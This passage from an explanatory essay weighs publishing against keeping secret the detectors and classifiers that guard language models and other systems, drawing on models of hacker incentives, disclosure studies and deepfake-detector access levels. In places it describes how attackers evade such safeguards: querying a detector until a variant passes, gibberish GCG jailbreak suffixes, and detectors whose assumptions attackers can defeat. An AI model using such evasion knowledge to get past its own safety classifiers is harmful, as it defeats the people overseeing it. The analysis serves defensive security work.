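where w gives more weight to greater skill. Examining an open system is free, while examining a closed one costs k. A hacker who would gain V from a flaw therefore chooses the closed system when

V · (P_closed − P_open) > k

where each P is the hacker's expected chance of being first. A closed system can be attractive because it has fewer competitors.

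Suppose a hacker has a 40% chance of being first at an open system and a 70% chance at a closed one that costs 6 to examine. A malicious hacker who would gain 50 expects 20 from the open system and 35 − 6 = 29 from the closed one, so he chooses the closed one. A good-faith hacker who would gain 10 expects 4 from the open system and 7 − 6 = 1 from the closed one, so he chooses the open one. The cost of examining the closed system deters both hackers, but deters the good-faith hacker more.

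Park and Park prove that this difference persists when hackers vary in skill and motivation and there are many systems of different value. When someone finds a flaw, the first finder is more likely to be malicious if the system is closed. If there are enough hackers, and malicious ones are more likely to have very large potential gains, a closed system is also more likely to have its flaw found first by a malicious hacker even when the comparison includes systems where nobody finds a flaw. The number of hackers need not be huge. If hackers choose systems independently and an average of five choose a given system, the chance that nobody examines it is below 1%.

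In the simplest version, with two hackers and two systems, the result can fail when examining the closed system costs more than half of what a malicious hacker would gain. Both hackers may then ignore the closed system, so secrecy protects it. The proofs also assume that at least some good-faith hackers can examine open systems at no cost. Park and Park say that their results do not automatically extend to cases where everyone faces even a small cost, although they expect open systems to remain safer in practice.

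### Whether detectors fit the model

The history of detectors fits one of the model's predictions, that good-faith researchers tend to study open systems. Wagner and Soto attacked pH because they could get its source code, and Xu and colleagues chose two PDF classifiers partly for the same reason. But researchers also attacked Cylance's closed product, and this record can't show how many malicious people secretly studied closed detectors.

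The model's assumption that an open detector takes less effort to examine than a closed one fits less well. Carlini, Rando and colleagues failed to reproduce most of the image defenses whose code they tried, so an open detector can be hard to examine. A closed detector can also be easy to examine if it answers unlimited queries. The difference in effort that the model relies on may therefore be small.

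The most doubtful assumption is that a good-faith discovery makes the system safer. Park and Park assume that good-faith hackers report flaws and try to get them fixed, but their model doesn't include what happens after discovery. An invented example shows how much this omission matters. Suppose malicious hackers are the first to find 10% of the flaws discovered in open systems and 30% of those discovered in closed ones, and that attackers exploit every reported flaw that nobody fixes. The table gives the chance that attackers end up exploiting a system's flaw.

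| Reported flaws that get fixed | Open system, always examined | Closed system, always examined | Closed system, examined half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| One in five | 82% | 86% | 43% |

The open system is safest when owners fix every reported flaw. If they fix few, openness loses most of its advantage, and a closed system that often escapes attention becomes much safer. Park and Park focus on cases with enough hackers that someone almost always examines both systems, but many detectors attract little attention.

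Some detectors are easier to fix than others. BlackBerry updated Cylance's product within days, whereas repeated retraining did not protect Hosseini and colleagues' image detector from fresh attacks. An ordinary software flaw is often a specific mistake that a developer can correct. But if a detector's central assumption is wrong, for example that jailbreaks always produce unusual hidden states, developers may have to design a new detector.

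Park and Park also discuss AI tools that find software flaws faster than human developers can fix them. They suggest that this could reduce the rewards for good-faith work and raise them for malicious work, which would strengthen their conclusion about who finds flaws first. Reported flaws would also be less likely to be fixed, which would weaken the link between that conclusion and actual security.

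### When disclosure helps attackers more

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the lawyer Peter Swire (2004) tried to reconcile the computer security view with the military tradition of keeping defenses secret. He sorted disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
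| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

The perplexity filter probably belongs in the top row, since anyone could see that GCG's suffixes were gibberish. Fox-IT's discovery of the stray space in Cobalt Strike's replies is closer to information sharing, because publishing it let every defender search for the servers but also showed their operators what to remove.

Swire attributes much of the disagreement between the two traditions to repeated attacks. An earlier draft of his theory, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), compares a defense to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first intruder, but others learn where it is and walk around it. Computer attackers can often try again easily and tell one another what they learn, so hiding a defense works less well than it would against a single attack. A defender can regain some surprise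 by filling in old pits and digging new ones between attacks. Detectors with random or changing keys use the same idea.

Swire contrasts the pit, which an intruder discovers by falling in, with a hidden camera, which an intruder may never notice. Secrecy therefore protects surveillance for longer. In a comment on Adam Shostack's security blog, Swire called surveillance the one clear area where everything depends on keeping sources and methods secret. He also agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attack.

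When a detector raises an alarm, the operator can block the input at once or only record it for later investigation. If the input is blocked, the attacker learns that this version failed and can try another. Silent recording tells the attacker much less, but it lets the attack go ahead. Fox-IT silently recorded what it detected using the stray space while it kept its method private. A company guarding a language model can't rely on silent recording where one harmful answer could do serious damage.

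Swire argues that the case for openness is strongest when many outside parties need a defense and there is no way to inform only the friendly ones. Secrecy suits an organization that can identify its own defenders and order them to adopt improvements. A free prompt filter for thousands of small developers fits the first description, and a classifier that one company runs on its own servers is closer to the second. But owners are biased judges of how much secrecy they need. The 2001 draft argues that companies with monopoly power, and government agencies that face no competition, tend to hide more than is good for society.

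### Flaws that are hard to patch

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against borrowing their publication rules from computer security. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders because a developer can write a complete fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in physical locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Defenders had no simple, fully effective remedy short of abandoning master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks in every building.

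Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many kinds of AI misuse resemble the lock problem because they exploit social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The fraud works because people recognize one another by voice, a useful habit that nobody can update the way they would update a program.

A company that hosts its own classifier can replace it for every user at once, so it can spread a fix as easily as it could for a website, but finding a fix may still be hard. Shevlane and Dafoe treat finding and spreading a fix as separate questions, and ask whether a weakness is part of a system's foundations or whether a superficial change could remove it. Hosting makes it easy to correct a coding error or a badly chosen threshold, but it doesn't help if attackers can always keep the detection statistic within its normal range.

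Shevlane and Dafoe give the design of a detection system as an example of defensive knowledge that attackers can also use. They cite Grover, a model that both writes fake news articles and detects them. When its developers used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make a detector freely available.

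How much a publication helps attackers also depends on what they could discover alone. Those who gain most can use the knowledge but could not have found it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This zone differs for each part of a publication. A new idea helps skilled attackers who had not thought of it, code helps less skilled ones, and fitted parameters help those who can't afford to train the model. Withholding code while publishing the idea would therefore do little to stop the best attackers but could slow many others.

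Researchers sometimes justify publishing by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning and suggest asking what rule the whole field should follow. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They support this with reasoning and examples instead of measurements, and set aside the wider benefits of open science.

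### Honest people kept in the dark

Secrecy can also hurt a classifier's owner through its effect on honest people. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied classifiers such as credit scores, where people change their behavior to get a better result. If the owner hides the classifier f, people guess at it from the decisions they see and respond to their own estimate f̂. The "price of opacity" is

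POP = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

where the first term is the classifier's error rate when people respond to their estimate, and the second is its error rate when they respond to the real thing. A positive price means that hiding the classifier made it less accurate.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a credit score of at least 50, and applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 10 points through tricks such as opening extra accounts. The bank sets the cutoff at 60. If it publishes the cutoff, everyone who starts at 50 or above can reach it and everyone below 50 falls short, so the bank makes no mistakes.

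If the bank hides its cutoff of 60 and applicants believe it is 58, those who start between 50 and 58 raise their scores only to 58, and those between 58 and 60 see no need to change. The bank rejects all of them, although it wanted to accept them. If applicants instead believe the cutoff is 63, those who start between 50 and 53 think they can't reach it and don't try, so the bank wrongly rejects them. A small error in applicants' estimates can therefore change the decision for a much wider range of starting scores.

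Ghalme and colleagues proved that hiding a classifier raises its error rate whenever the share of people whose result changes is more than twice the error rate when the classifier is public. They then tested a classifier designed to withstand gaming on 20,222 loan records from the lending website Prosper. Hiding it raised its error rate by about 9 percentage points when simulated applicants had seen few decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had little information, roughly half of the creditworthy ones who would have succeeded under a public classifier failed under a hidden one. People with few social connections did worse because they had fewer decisions to learn from.

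Secrecy can also reduce a classifier's error, because people's mistakes about the rule sometimes correct the classifier's. In the loan example, the bank wants qualified applicants to cross the line, so their confusion harms it. A detector's operator wants attackers to misjudge the threshold, so confusion mostly helps the operator if nearly everyone who tries to change their score is an attacker.

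People who mean no harm also adapt to detectors. A software company may repackage a program that antivirus products keep flagging, and a user may reword a prompt after a filter rejects it. They can't do this efficiently without knowing what caused the alarm. Secrecy does the most harm when a detector has many false positives and its users have good reasons to correct them. An operator could reduce that harm without publishing the formula by letting people appeal to a human reviewer.

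### Attacks on software after disclosure

Records of real attacks on software provide some evidence about disclosure. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, compared attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch, and published flaws with one. On average, the patched flaws attracted the most attacks. Attacks on previously secret flaws spiked after a patch was released, then declined. These results are plausible because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and many users are slow to install it.

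A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, found that publishing the full details of a flaw made attacks start sooner and reach a larger share of potential targets, but did not change the total number of attacks. Full disclosure had a greater effect when researchers were reporting many flaws at once, which suggests that attackers took advantage of overworked defenders.

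Both studies are about disclosing flaws, so they apply more directly to publishing an evasion than to publishing a detector. If detectors follow the same pattern, publishing one would mainly make evasion happen sooner. An earlier attack can do more harm if defenders need the time to prepare a replacement, but it can do less if they learn of the weakness before they depend on the detector.

### Degrees of access

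Defenders have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) examines these options for detectors of fake video. The paper comes from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, news organizations and civil society groups, and it draws on three workshops with ten specialists. It explains that a detector becomes easier to evade as more people gain access to it, but that journalists and human rights workers outside the large companies need access too. It ranks five levels of access from most to least revealing.

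| Access to the detector | Expected consequence |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the trained model | Determined attackers can hide the flaws it looks for |
| Anyone can send unlimited queries | Determined attackers eventually find a version that passes |
| The design is public, but the trained model is private | Evasion may take much more effort |
| Approved users can send limited queries | Trusted groups can share results at little cost to effectiveness |
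| One organization uses it privately | Evasion is hardest, but the detector still misses unfamiliar kinds of fakes |

Leibowicz and colleagues consider unlimited queries more dangerous than a published design, which agrees with the experiments in which feedback helped attackers more than knowledge of the defense did. They calculate that an attacker would need an average of 1,000 variations of a video to get past a detector that is 99.9% accurate, assuming each variation has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of passing. Variations of the same video tend to resemble one another, so the real number could be quite different.

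Keeping a poor detector secret doesn't make it accurate. In a contest that Facebook funded, the program that did best on videos Facebook had made for it was about 83% accurate on those, but only 57% accurate on videos from real users, even though the users hadn't made them to evade detection. The best program on the users' videos was 65% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

Leibowicz and colleagues recommend a middle level of exposure. A few trusted organizations would share the strongest detectors, while journalists and civil society groups would have monitored access to weaker ones and could refer the most serious cases to those organizations. Vetted access could still be abused. In one of the paper's scenarios, a government steals a reporter's password and uses the detector to test its propaganda in advance. Vetting might also leave groups in poorer countries without access. Leibowicz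 and colleagues rely on judgment and imagined cases, did not test the arrangement, and conclude that no single approach is best.

Operators can also limit what they reveal when they act on an alarm. Removing a video as soon as it is flagged gives its maker the clearest signal that it was detected. Acting later against the account, without saying which video prompted the action, reveals less, and using results only for overall statistics reveals nothing. But Leibowicz and colleagues note that people may not trust a claim that a video is fake if nobody explains how the detector reached that conclusion.

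### What companies publish and withhold

AI companies give outsiders different levels of access to the classifiers that guard language models. Meta has released the weights of its Llama Guard and Prompt Guard classifiers, so anyone can run them privately. Google offers Model Armor as a service and keeps its design private. Anthropic described in early 2025 how it trained its constitutional classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, but did not release the classifiers. It also offered rewards to outsiders who could defeat a public demonstration.

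Whether a company releases its classifiers depends partly on who needs them. Meta's classifiers are meant for developers who run their own models, so those developers need copies. Anthropic runs its classifiers on its own service, where it can limit queries, suspend accounts and replace a classifier without asking users to install anything. Outside researchers can examine Anthropic's published method but can't independently check the trained classifiers' results.

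Elastic, a security company that bought the sponsor of the first malware evasion contest, publishes many of its detection rules and pays researchers who report ways around them. A detection rule describes suspicious behavior on a computer, such as one program starting another in an unusual way. Park and Park include payments and legal protection for researchers in their definition of openness, and bounties like Elastic's raise the reward for reporting a weakness instead of exploiting it. Elastic also employs people to rewrite the rules and can send updates to its customers. The assumption that reported flaws get fixed therefore fits Elastic's rules better than it fits an unmaintained research detector.

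Delayed release gives defenders time to prepare, but others may shorten the delay. In February 2019 OpenAI began releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages, withholding the largest versions because it feared people would use them to produce fake text. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, two master's students copied and published a version to show that withholding it was futile. One of the students pointed out that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month. The comparison works only if a fix can be ready in a month, which is realistic for many software flaws but less so for a detector whose basic assumption has failed.

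Operators can also publish a detector's general design while withholding the details that would help attackers most. Uber, for instance, could let outsiders examine the design of its customer-service filter but keep the list of permitted requests private. But it could not replace the list as freely as a cipher key, because the list has to match what customers need to ask.
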